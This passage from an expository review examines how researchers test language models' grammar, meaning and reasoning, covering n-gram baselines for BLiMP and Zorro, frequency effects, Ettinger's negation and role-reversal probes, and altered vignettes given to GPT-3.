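A model can also pass through several stages during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters from the first training steps. At first the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", regardless of the subject, because "is" is more common. Then their choices began to depend on the word just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects directly before the verb, and fell just as sharply for singular subjects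 separated from the verb by a plural noun. Accuracy then improved in all conditions. Average accuracy across conditions rose only gradually, so the average alone would not have revealed these changes.

People also make more agreement errors when a noun of the wrong number comes between the subject and the verb, so these errors don't prove that a speaker or a model lacks the rule. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that short word sequences may explain part of what models do in the middle stage, and are not just a flaw in the tests. In most real sentences the subject is close to the verb, so a model that mostly tracks short sequences will write largely grammatical text.

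### What baseline models expose

Working out by hand which shortcuts a test permits is slow, and it's easy to miss one. It's quicker to check whether a baseline model, such as a 5-gram model, passes the test.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, did this for an experiment on syntactic priming. After reading a sentence with a certain structure, people expect that structure more, even when the words are different. In 2019 Grusha Prasad, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen had looked for the same effect in 75 recurrent networks, an older type that reads a text word by word. They trained each network a little further on 20 sentences of one type and measured how far surprisal fell on 50 new sentences. There were seven types, five with relative clauses and two without. Two of the relative-clause types look like this:

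- The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers. (The cake is the object of "baked".)
- The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers. (The baker is the subject of "baked".)

Surprisal fell more when the further training and the test used the same type. Prasad and her colleagues took this as a sign that the networks represented the structure of the sentences.

Kodner and Gupta repeated the procedure with an n-gram model, which uses only sequences of up to four words. For six of the seven types, it too showed a larger drop on the same type. They then gave the original networks the 20 sentences with the words in random order, which destroys the syntax but keeps the vocabulary. The result again held for six of the seven types, but the exception was a different type, so at least one of the two baselines reproduced the effect for every type.

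Kodner and Gupta suspected both routes beforehand. Sentences of the cake type often contain the sequence "that the", which never appears in the baker type. Because all the sentences had to make sense, verbs that suit one type also tend to appear with similar words elsewhere.

The baseline effects were smaller than the original ones, and much smaller for the n-gram model. But Prasad and her colleagues had set no minimum effect size, so the baselines met their criterion. The original networks may also have represented some syntax. Kodner and Gupta think the larger effect more likely came from a combination of word order and vocabulary, but they did not test this by building a model that combines the two.

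Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used the same method on whole benchmarks. They tested BabyBERTa, a small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) trained on about five million tokens of speech to children. As baselines, they trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. At least one of these baselines matched or beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 datasets in Zorro, a benchmark in BLiMP's format with simpler vocabulary. The same was true of about a third of BLiMP's 67 datasets; the paper reports 21 in one place and 23 in another.

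These counts mix two kinds of result. On BLiMP's dataset about "only" and "ever", where the grammatical sentence begins with "only", the word-based 5-gram model scored 98 per cent and BabyBERTa 72, so this dataset is a weak test. But in about half of the BLiMP datasets where a baseline beat BabyBERTa, the baseline itself scored below 65 per cent, and in some cases well below chance. The baseline scored higher on these because BabyBERTa did so badly, so the results are little evidence that the tests are weak.

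Nor do the baselines discredit the datasets on which they fail. The table gives four from Zorro, with scores in per cent.

| | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 72.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 64.9 | 51.0 | 46.4 |
| What a reflexive can refer to | 89.4 | 45.9 | 3.6 |
| Questions out of a coordination | 97.1 | 43.4 | 55.6 |

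BabyBERTa must have learned something here that a window of five words doesn't provide, but it need not be the rule. A baseline's failure excludes only the patterns that the baseline could have used, and no 5-gram model can use "agree with the first noun" once the first noun is far enough away. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues likewise say that larger networks tested on BLiMP's distracting nouns have clearly learned a long-distance pattern, but that it could be either the rule or "agree with the first noun".

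They also wrote simple rules for every dataset to look for other kinds of patterns. For example, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves one Zorro dataset about islands. The rules scored 94 per cent on Zorro and 84 per cent on BLiMP, where GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent.

This is weaker evidence than the 5-gram results. The researchers could look at the items to see what distinguished the right answers, whereas a language model never sees the test's labels during training. On Zorro's dataset about what a reflexive can refer to, their rule accepts the sentence whose fourth-last word ends in "ing". It gets every item right, but it's hard to see how ordinary English text would teach a model to prefer such sentences. A shortcut is a serious alternative only if the model could have learned it from its training text. The shortcuts used by the 5-gram models meet this condition, because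 those models learned them from text.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend example sentences from linguists' publications instead. Their collection has 519 sentence types, each in eight versions that differ in wording but not in structure. A learner that goes by structure should rate the eight versions alike. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a type and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55, which seems to show that the models depend on particular words. But steady ratings aren't evidence of grammar, because a model that counted three-word sequences varied by only 0.33.

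### Does sensitivity to frequency rule out a rule?

Dependence on particular words is also the basis of a more general argument. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, note that researchers often take effects of word frequency to mean that models have no abstract rules. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

- A grammatical rule mentions categories, such as "subject" and "plural", and no particular words.
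- So a learner that has the rule does equally well on common and rare words.
- Language models do better on common words.
- So language models do not have the rule.

The statement about what rules mention is true by definition, and plenty of evidence indicates that models do better on common words, at least for verbs. (Charles Yu and three colleagues reported in 2020 that models' grammatical knowledge was no better for common nouns.) The weak point is the inference from what the rule mentions to how the learner performs. A learner has to know a word's category before it can apply the rule, and it may know this less well for a rare word. Other influences can also affect its answer after it has applied the rule.

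Research on children's language has also found that frequent word forms reduce errors where they are correct and cause errors where a rarer form is correct. If such effects ruled out a rule, children would have no grammatical rules. A few theorists might accept that conclusion, but most people who use the argument against language models presumably would not.

Wei and colleagues made the question testable by describing three kinds of learner. An ideal rule learner never misjudges a word and shows no effect of frequency. An item-specific learner has learned only which words it has seen together. The third learner falls between these two: it has the rule but sometimes misclassifies a singular word as plural or the reverse. Its agreement errors should be about as common as its mistakes about the number of the subject or the verb.

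The researchers trained BERT from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so they knew how often every word and subject-verb pair had occurred. Some of the test sentences were nonsense, such as "The isometry in the gulf markets santa catalina island", where only the subject shows which verb form is right. On these, BERT chose the wrong form in 15.6 per cent of cases if the subject and verb had occurred together in training and in 17.6 per cent if they never had. On natural sentences the figures were 3.3 and 8.8 per cent. An item-specific learner, which only stores the pairs it has seen, would be wrong half the time on new pairs, so these results rule it out.

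Yet BERT wasn't an ideal rule learner either. On the nonsense sentences, its error rate was 2.2 per cent when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5 per cent when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat", for instance, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

A verb form that is common overall is usually also common relative to its competitor, so Wei and colleagues changed the training text to separate the two kinds of frequency. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put a set number of those sentences back, and trained a new BERT on each version of the text.

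In one series, the singular and plural forms of each verb were equally frequent, with between 1 and 10,000 occurrences of each. Errors fell steadily as verbs became more frequent. To find out why, the researchers trained small classifiers to identify the grammatical number of the subject and of the verb from BERT's internal states. The subject's number was equally easy to identify at every verb frequency. The verb's number was hard to identify when the verb was rare, and this improved only after BERT had seen roughly 10 to 100 examples of the verb. The combined errors of the two classifiers came close to BERT's agreement errors, as expected if BERT has learned the agreement rule but sometimes misclassifies a word's number. The frequency effect in this series is therefore not evidence against BERT having the rule.

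In the other series, the correct form's frequency stayed the same while its competitor became more common. BERT made more agreement errors, although the classifier could read the verb's number as well as before. BERT therefore had the information it needed but still predicted the more common form. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT had learned the rule and something overrode it, or whether it had learned no rule for such verbs.

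A small calculation shows that the first reading is at least possible. Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure that a sentence needs a singular verb. Suppose also that "combat" is 100 times as likely among plural verbs as "combats" is among singular ones. Then

P(combats) : P(combat) = 0.95 × 1 : 0.05 × 100 = 0.95 : 5

and the model prefers the wrong form by about five to one, even though it treats the rule as strict and is nearly sure of the subject. If it were 99.9 per cent sure, it would prefer the right form by about ten to one. A strong effect of relative frequency can therefore come from a little uncertainty about the subject. Wei and colleagues did not test this account, and their results don't exclude a model that follows the rule for some verbs and habit for others.

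Studdiford and Misra tried to eliminate word statistics as a clue to whether a noun was singular or plural. They used two models that accept both images and text, and added one new singular noun and one new plural noun to the vocabulary. The models had no access to the nouns' spelling, so they could not use a final "s" to identify the plural. The captions were the same for both nouns, as in "Do you see the ____?", and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. Training changed only the lists of numbers that represented the two nouns.

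Afterwards, the models chose the right verb form for the new nouns more often than chance, even with three distracting nouns in between, though less often than for familiar nouns. Memorised noun-verb pairs can't explain this, because the new nouns had never occurred with a verb form that agreed with them. The models must have some representation of number that they can apply to a new word based on a picture. Analogy could still explain the result, because training moved each new noun's representation towards those of known nouns of the same number, and a learner that treats nouns with similar representations alike would also choose the right verb form.

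A frequency effect is sometimes evidence against a rule. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained five kinds of small network on sets of verb forms in which an irregular pattern was rare, as common as the regular one, or dominant. When 90 per cent of the verbs followed the irregular pattern, the networks got 88 to 90 per cent of those forms right and did poorly on the regular verbs. A learner whose general rule is the regular pattern should be able to apply it even when few verbs follow it. The networks' accuracy depended on how common the whole pattern was, which uncertainty about individual words cannot explain so easily.

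### Frequency in tasks other than grammar

The same dispute arises over tasks with explicit rules. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, gave language models such tasks. They expected systems trained to predict text to do better when the correct answer was likely text. One task was to decode a message in which each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy was 51 per cent when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. Models also did better when the task itself was more common. For example, they were better at moving letters 13 places, a popular choice on the internet, than 12.

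McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that unlikely answers are harder for the models, not that the models can't produce them. They are right to limit the claim, because the calculation about "combat" applies here too. If a model decodes every letter with certainty, the sentence's likelihood makes no difference. If it is unsure of a few letters, it will favour the likelier sentence, which helps with ordinary messages and hurts with odd ones. So the gap between 51 and 13 per cent shows that GPT-4 decoded unreliably, which is already clear from the 51 per cent. We can't tell from the gap whether the model had a general method.

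In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Its decoding accuracy still depended on how likely the message was, rising from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. But o1 handled unusual versions of several tasks almost as well as the usual ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent.

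Scores this close to the ceiling can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Even in the acronym task, it produced far more text in its hidden reasoning for the unusual version. GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But the results still show that a frequency effect can persist after a model has become good at the rare cases, and that the amount of reasoning a model produces may reveal the effect when accuracy doesn't.

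Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, directly compared grammar with other abilities. They counted how often the seven-token sequences in each test item occur in the public training text of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On questions about everyday physical tasks, accuracy was up to 20 points higher when the wording of the correct answer was comparatively common. On BLiMP's agreement and argument-structure items, common wording made little difference to accuracy.

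The second experiment by Ruzzetti and colleagues seems to count against this. They replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, mostly rarer words. Accuracy fell most on tests outside grammar, with one model dropping from 80 to 58 per cent on a test of cause and effect. But accuracy on subject-verb agreement also fell, from 87–90 per cent to about 75. A model that had learned a rule of agreement shouldn't lose 12 to 14 points because "reports" was replaced with "stories".

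Rarity may not have caused the loss. White and Arase also replaced BLiMP's words with very rare ones, and accuracy over the whole benchmark fell by at most 2.6 points. They rebuilt the datasets so that the new words kept the contrast in each pair. Ruzzetti and colleagues substituted synonyms automatically, which produced some odd sentences, such as "Vanessa did search that museum" for "Vanessa did explore that museum". They used another language model to check a sample, and it classified about 95 per cent of the sentences as keeping their meaning, but this doesn't establish that each pair still had exactly one grammatical member. Until someone checks that, White and Arase's smaller figure is the better estimate of how much rare words lower grammar scores.

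Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the items. They gave each model the first half of an item and recorded whether it completed the rest word for word, and the probability it assigned to the rest. They added two standard measures for detecting whether a text was in the training data. None of these predicted which items a model would get right any better than assuming it would get them all right. Familiar wording helps these models with some tasks, but memorising the test items word for word doesn't explain why.

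## Diagnostic tests taken from studies of human word prediction

Grammar tests reveal little about what a model does with meaning. Ettinger compiled three sets of sentences with the last word missing to test whether a model takes account of the situation a text describes, who did what to whom, and the word "not". She ran them on the two sizes of BERT, which Google released in 2018 with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Her scores are therefore out of date, but her way of checking what produced them is still useful.

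All the sentences come from experiments in which people's early brain response to a word, the N400, did not match their considered judgement. Each sentence must therefore contain information that changes the judgement but hardly affects the N400. A model that relies on simple cues is likely to miss the same information, so these sentences are hard tests.

### A word that depends on the situation

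The first set, CPRAG-102, has 34 two-sentence contexts with three completions each. In one, a man catches a pass and scores another touchdown, then the second sentence says he enjoyed nothing more than "a good game of ____". The expected word is "football", and the wrong ones are "baseball" and "monopoly". The second sentence would suit any game, so the reader has to infer the sport from the first. Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas, who ran the human experiment in 1999, found evidence in the N400 that people had some expectation of words like "baseball", which are in the same category as the right answer, even though people almost never write them in the blank.

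BERT-large ranked the expected word first in 35.3 per cent of the contexts and among its top five in 52.9 per cent. In 79.4 per cent, it gave the expected word a higher probability than either wrong word. This fell to 58.8 per cent when Ettinger required the probabilities to differ by more than 0.01 in the expected word's favour. She calls that margin very generous, since people's cloze probabilities for right and wrong words are much further apart.

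She then damaged the contexts to see which parts BERT needed. In one version she shuffled the words of the first sentence, and in another she cut the second sentence to the two words before the blank ("game of" in the football item). The table gives BERT-large's accuracy in per cent.

| | Intact | First sentence shuffled | Second sentence cut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected word ranked first | 35.3 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 10.0 |
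| Expected word in the top five | 52.9 | 39.2 | 32.4 | 21.3 |

Both changes lowered accuracy, so BERT apparently used word order and the more distant words. Some of the loss, though, may have occurred just because scrambled text is unlike anything in the training data. Some answers stayed correct, and many of these came from contexts with a telltale word, such as "touchdown" for "football", "checkmate" for "chess" and "stone-washed" for "jeans". A model that has learned which words occur together can get these right without working out what situation the text describes.

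BERT-large's errors on items without such a word fit this explanation. In one item, Pablo has bought lumber for shelves, wants to cut it, and asks a neighbour if he can borrow her ____. The model's five most likely words were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". None of these is used to cut wood, though people do borrow some of them.

### Who served whom

The second set, ROLE-88, has 44 pairs of sentences. One pair is "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ____" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" exchanged. "Served" suits only the first version. Both versions contain the same words, so a model has to use their order to work out who does the serving, and know what waitresses and customers typically do. In the human study (Wing-Yee Chow and three colleagues, 2016), the N400 to "served" was about the same in both versions, but people filling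 in the blank did distinguish them, with an average difference in cloze probability of 0.233.

BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the right version in 86.4 per cent of cases, but the difference exceeded 0.01 in only 43.2 per cent. The second figure is hard to interpret because these contexts allow many verbs, so even a good verb may have a low probability. If "served" had a probability of 0.008 in the right version and 0.0001 in the wrong one, it would be 80 times as probable, but the difference would still be below 0.01. A difference in surprisal, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, would have separated weak sensitivity to roles from the effect of a wide choice of verbs.

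As a control, Ettinger replaced the nouns with generic words, writing "one" for "customer" and "other" for "waitress". BERT-large's top five predictions included the verb people most often chose in 37.5 per cent of the intact sentences. This fell to 18.2 per cent when the first noun was replaced, 21.6 when the second was, and 14.8 when both were. BERT-base, the smaller version, started at 27.3 per cent and dropped only 1.2 points when the first noun was replaced and 4.6 when the second was, so it seems to have relied mainly on one noun or the other. With both nouns replaced, BERT-large's correct predictions must have come from the rest of the sentence, perhaps from words such as "restaurant".

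Both models still ranked "served" first after "which waitress the customer had", although BERT-large gave it a probability 0.6 lower than when the nouns were in the right order. This drop shows that BERT-large was sensitive to the order of the nouns. Ettinger therefore attributes the error to weak knowledge of events, or of what a role implies, rather than to insensitivity to word order.

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, added two comparisons to the full set of Chow's sentences. They tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and measured how much the surprisal of the verb rose in the implausible version:

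S(verb | implausible context) − S(verb | plausible context)

| Change | Plausible / implausible | People's early response | Rise in the models' surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns swapped | which customer the waitress served / which waitress the customer served | hardly differs | small, and absent in the smallest GPT-2 |
| Verb form changed | The hearty meal was devoured / devouring | hardly differs | largest |
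| Noun replaced | which illustrator / readers the author had hired | differs at once | larger than for swapped nouns |

The first two changes both assign the nouns to the wrong roles, and people's early response to them is similar. The models reacted weakly to swapping the nouns but strongly to the other change. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied on particular words and word forms, since swapping the nouns is the only change that leaves all the words the same.

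Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared whole sentences in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The models' internal states for "The lawyer saved the author" were more similar to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning as the original. People who rated such sentences judged the ones with the same meaning to be more similar. Some components of BERT did track who did what to whom, but this information had little influence on the overall representation. All the models in these role-reversal studies date from 2023 or earlier, so the results shouldn't be assumed to apply to current ones.

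### "A robin is not a ____"

The third set, NEG-136, tests negation and produced the suite's best-known result. Its simple part pairs 18 nouns with categories. For example, "bird" and "tree" are the candidate completions for "A robin is a ____" and "A robin is not a ____". Completing both sentences correctly requires knowing what a robin is and that "not" reverses which completion is true. Ettinger scored these items by truth, because so many words can follow "A robin is not a" that people would not settle on one. In the original experiment, by Ira Fischler and four colleagues (1983), the N400 indicated that people expected "bird" more than "tree" whether or not the sentence contained "not".

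Both versions of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones. In the affirmative sentences, the right category was always among the top five words. When BERT ranked another word first, that word was always the sentence's subject noun repeated, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Adding "not" changed the predictions very little. BERT-large's top five predictions for "A robin is not a ____" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

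The affirmative score may reflect excellent knowledge of categories, but a model that had only stored the link between "robin" and "bird" would get the same 100 per cent, and would get 0 per cent once "not" was added.

The rest of NEG-136 comes from a 2008 study by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg, who suspected that people handle negation better in sentences someone might naturally say. A natural item is "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ____", with "easy" and "difficult" as candidates. A less natural one is "Vitamins and proteins aren't very ____", with "good" and "bad". The table shows the percentage of items for which BERT gave the true completion the higher probability.

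| | Natural, affirmative | Natural, negative | Less natural, affirmative | Less natural, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 75.0 | 100 | 75.0 | 0 |

The less natural sentences show that BERT-large does not understand "not" perfectly, although the natural sentences alone would suggest that it does, because the word has the same meaning in both. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself helped BERT. She thinks statements like the natural ones are more common in the training text, though she did not count them.

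Her examples would also fit a more specific pattern, a tendency to put a favourable adjective after "isn't very". BERT-large's top predictions there were mostly favourable, such as "effective", "easy", "nice" and "good". This tendency would produce both the true answer about quitting ("easy") and the false one about vitamins ("good"). Ettinger did not test this, but another of her examples is also evidence against BERT-large understanding "not". Its top five words for a fast-food dinner on a first date included "good", "nice" and "romantic" both with and without the negation.

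### Is the robin item fair?

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, object that the robin sentences mix negation with stored facts. A strong association between "robin" and "bird" could outweigh whatever a model has learned about "not". Only a few words can complete the affirmative sentence, but a great many can complete the negative one, so a model's top prediction for the negative sentence is a poor measure of what it has learned about "not".

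Ettinger's main comparison avoids the second problem, since it only tests whether "tree" is more probable than "bird", but it has a related one. As Hu and colleagues showed for minimal pairs, the probability of a sentence depends on how often people have reason to convey its message. People usually deny things that somebody might believe, so they have little reason to write that a robin is not a tree. Text therefore does little to make a model rank "tree" above "bird". The 0 per cent shows that BERT's probabilities do not follow truth in this kind of sentence, but it is weaker evidence that BERT has learned nothing about "not".

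The test by Kletz and colleagues puts the necessary facts into the item. They start with a text such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____" and keep it only if the model's top word is "smoke". Then they change it in four ways:

- With "doesn't like" in the first sentence, "smoke" contradicts the text, so the model should stop predicting it.
- With "isn't happy" in the second sentence, "smoke" is again contradictory.
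- With both negations, "smoke" makes sense again. A model that merely avoids repeating a word after "not" fails here.
- With "very happy" in the second sentence, nothing relevant has changed. If the model drops "smoke" anyway, its reaction to "isn't" may be a reaction to any added word.

Of the four models tested, only RoBERTa-large came reasonably close to the expected pattern. Negation had little effect on BERT-base's predictions. BERT-large passed the basic test but failed the controls, so it may have passed without using the meaning of "not". All four models still ranked the forbidden word first in many cases.

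### What 18 sentences can support

Eighteen failures out of 18 are unlikely to be due to chance, since a model that could pass 15 per cent of such items would fail all 18 only about one time in 20. The perfect score on natural negative sentences is much less secure. The natural and less natural items together come from 16 contexts, and every percentage is a multiple of 12.5, so each score probably rests on eight items. A model with a true success rate of 69 per cent would get all eight right about one time in 20.

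These calculations assume that the items are a fair sample of the sentences the conclusion is about. But the 18 robin-type sentences all have the same form, which makes them more like one sentence tried with 18 nouns. They support a firm conclusion about sentences of the form "An X is not a Y", but only a tentative one about negation in general. Ettinger warns that different wording may give different results.

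Small test sets are particularly bad for ranking models. BERT-large scored 79.4 per cent on the football-type items and BERT-base scored 73.5, a difference of two contexts out of 34.

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested far more negated sentences, 42,867 in all, covering many kinds of fact. BERT and two other types of model ranked possible completions in much the same order with and without the negation. BERT-large's top word was "fly" for both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____". Ettinger's result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of her 18 nouns, although the objection about stored facts applies here too.

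Kassner and Schütze also asked whether BERT failed because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. They trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". It correctly completed 90 per cent of the sentences it had seen, with or without "not", but only 20 per cent of new ones that followed from them. BERT had memorised negative facts without generalising from them, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. It did just as badly on new affirmative sentences, which suggests a general failure to generalise from this small corpus rather than a special problem with "not". When they trained BERT further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly.

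Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, enlarged two of Ettinger's sets. They used GPT-3 to write 750 pairs of role-reversal sentences and 750 pairs about categories, removed the bad ones by hand, and made another 770 category pairs from a template. On the affirmative category sentences, BERT-large's top five predictions included the intended word 100 per cent of the time in the original set, but 65 and 54 per cent in the new ones. On role reversal, RoBERTa-large fell from 56 to 26 per cent, and ALBERT, another BERT variant, replaced it as the top scorer.

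The new items are less clear than the old ones, so this result doesn't prove that the small sets overstated the models' ability. Shivagunde and colleagues asked two people to complete 100 sentences from each set. They gave the intended word in 58.5 and 45.5 per cent of the category sentences and in only 10 per cent of the role-reversal sentences. On the role-reversal sentences, their agreement with each other was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A low score on items to which people have no common answer is weak evidence about a model. The lack of a common answer also makes it less surprising that GPT-3 did badly on sentences it had written, because it could use any suitable verb when writing them but had to predict one particular verb to pass the test.

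On negation, they report that most models were more sensitive than the original set had suggested. BERT-base's score rose from 16.7 per cent to 53.5 on the template set and 35.9 on the GPT-3 set. But "sensitivity" here means only that the top prediction changed when "not" was added. A change from "A robin is a robin" to "A robin is not a bird" would count, so these figures do not contradict Ettinger's 0 per cent. Counting true completions can also mislead. *Life after BERT* (2022), an earlier study that ran Ettinger's sets on more models, describes an ALBERT model that predicted "vegetable" for both "An ant is a ____" and "An ant is not a ____", though it is true only in the second. The study attributes most of that model's 27.8 per cent on negative sentences to such mistakes. A good measure has to require both that the prediction changes and that the new one is true.

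Shivagunde and colleagues also calculated statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference between the two models that score best on it. Power was 0.26 for ROLE-88 and 0.01 for the simple negation set. It was 0.72 for the new role-reversal set and 1.00 for the category set written by GPT-3, but only 0.04 for the template set, despite its 770 pairs. The two best models on the template set scored 65.9 and 65.1 per cent, a difference so small that even a large set would rarely detect it. The number of items a test needs therefore depends on the size of the difference, and eighteen were enough to detect the gap between 100 and 0 per cent.

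### Negation in the models of 2026

Later models react to "not" much more reliably than BERT did, but often not strongly enough. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is (not) an amphibian is a ____", each with one right and one wrong candidate. The models chose correctly for 92 to 97 per cent of the affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negative ones, where guessing would give 50.

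The negation still shifted the odds towards the right answer in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, so the models weren't guessing. Suppose a model assigns "bird" 100 times the probability of "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a", and changing "can" to "cannot" makes the ratio 50 times smaller. "Bird" is then still twice as probable, so the model gives the wrong answer despite the large effect of the negation. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to parts of the network that promote words associated with the prompt regardless of "not". A model can therefore score near chance even when negation strongly affects its predictions.

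Models' accuracy also depends on the form of the negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix and as the word "not". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that models understand negation better when it is a prefix or suffix. A model that applies a general rule about the meaning of negation should handle "not likely" and "unlikely" equally well. But a model can also learn the typical contexts of "unlikely" without any such rule.

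The required answer format can matter just as much. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, showed small models ten worked examples, then asked which part of a new sentence the negation affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the answer is everything after "not". Qwen3-4B was right 76 per cent of the time when it had to write out the affected words, 33 per cent when asked for only the last of them, and never when asked to mark each word with a 0 or a 1. The last two scores can't be taken as measures of what it knows about negation.

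Commercial models still often ignore negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions, then repeated those they had answered correctly with a negation added, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 per cent, within a range of 37 to 71 per cent across all eight models. The questions are odd, and some people would probably miss the "not" too. Neither commercial model is its developer's strongest. However, the open models in the study repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, as one would expect if a strong association overrides the negation.

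Yoon and colleagues found that models often have a default reply to negated questions of a given type, so a changed answer can simply be that default. A model that always says "Paris" when someone asks what is not a country's capital will be right about every country except France. Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions made this worse. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, it raised the share of changed answers from 58 to 97 per cent on questions from the same source, but a single reply then made up about 92 per cent of the answers in a typical category. When that reply was also the answer to the original question, the model changed its answer in 19 per cent of cases, down from 34 per cent before fine-tuning.

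## Vignette studies and what happens when the vignettes are altered

Researchers also alter vignettes to see whether a model's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Ettinger made a similar alteration when she added "not" to her sentences about robins.

### What a vignette measures in people

Many vignettes have a wrong answer that people find tempting. In Peter Wason's card problem, from the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants say which cards they must turn over to test the claim that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would refute the claim. Most people pick A and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could refute it. One common explanation is that people look for cases that fit a claim instead of cases that would refute it.

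The wrong answer to a vignette is informative because psychologists know roughly which shortcuts people take and write the vignette so that a shortcut and sound reasoning lead to different answers. Joshua May, a philosopher interviewed in UAB Reporter (2026), notes that researchers created such tests to probe human biases and errors, not those of language models.

In some studies the comparison between versions matters more than any single answer. Azzurra Ruggeri and two colleagues (2017) told preschool children about Toma, who keeps arriving late at school. In one version the usual reason is a broken bicycle, while in the other the reasons vary, but half the time he is late because he could not find something. The best question about his next late arrival differs between versions, so a child who always asks about the bicycle passes only one.

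### GPT-3 on twelve vignettes

Binz and Schulz, whose 2022 preprint appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2023, gave GPT-3 twelve vignettes: three each on judging probabilities, choosing questions or tests, resisting a hasty answer, and cause and effect. Four of them went like this:

| | Correct answer | Common human answer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards: which to turn over? | A and 7 | A and 4 | A and 7 |
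| Cab: 15 per cent of cabs are blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says the cab was blue. How likely is that? | about 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bat and ball: together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Hospitals: does a small or a large one have more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies are boys? | the small one | about the same | about the same |

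GPT-3 got six of the twelve vignettes right, including both versions of the Toma story and all three on cause and effect. In the other six it made the mistake people commonly make, so all twelve answers were ones a person might give.

Binz and Schulz counted both the correct answer and the popular wrong one as human-like, which is a lenient criterion. When a vignette had only those two options, they added a third that was neither. In the Linda problem, the third option was that she belongs to the NRA, the American gun lobby. A model guessing at random among the three would therefore give a human-like answer two times out of three.

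The card problem also gives some reason to suspect that GPT-3 recalled the answer from memory. The model gave the textbook answer even though the prompt was inconsistent. The prompt describes cards with a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, apparently left over from another version of the problem, but then shows two letters.

Binz and Schulz then altered four of the vignettes. They first put the cards in the order 4, 7, A, K. Order makes no difference to the logic, but GPT-3 now chose A and K, which is neither the correct answer nor the popular one. It must have relied on something other than the logic of the claim in at least one of the two versions.

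In the second, Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that the cab was black, although the story mentions only green and blue cabs. GPT-3 answered 0.2, which is the witness's error rate. The answer should be zero or close to it, but the wording of the question suggests that black cabs exist, and Binz and Schulz did not test any people on it.

The third stated that "the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", which is impossible. GPT-3 still answered $0.10. This result is hard to interpret because many readers would assume a typing error and answer the familiar question, and GPT-3 had given the same wrong answer to that question.

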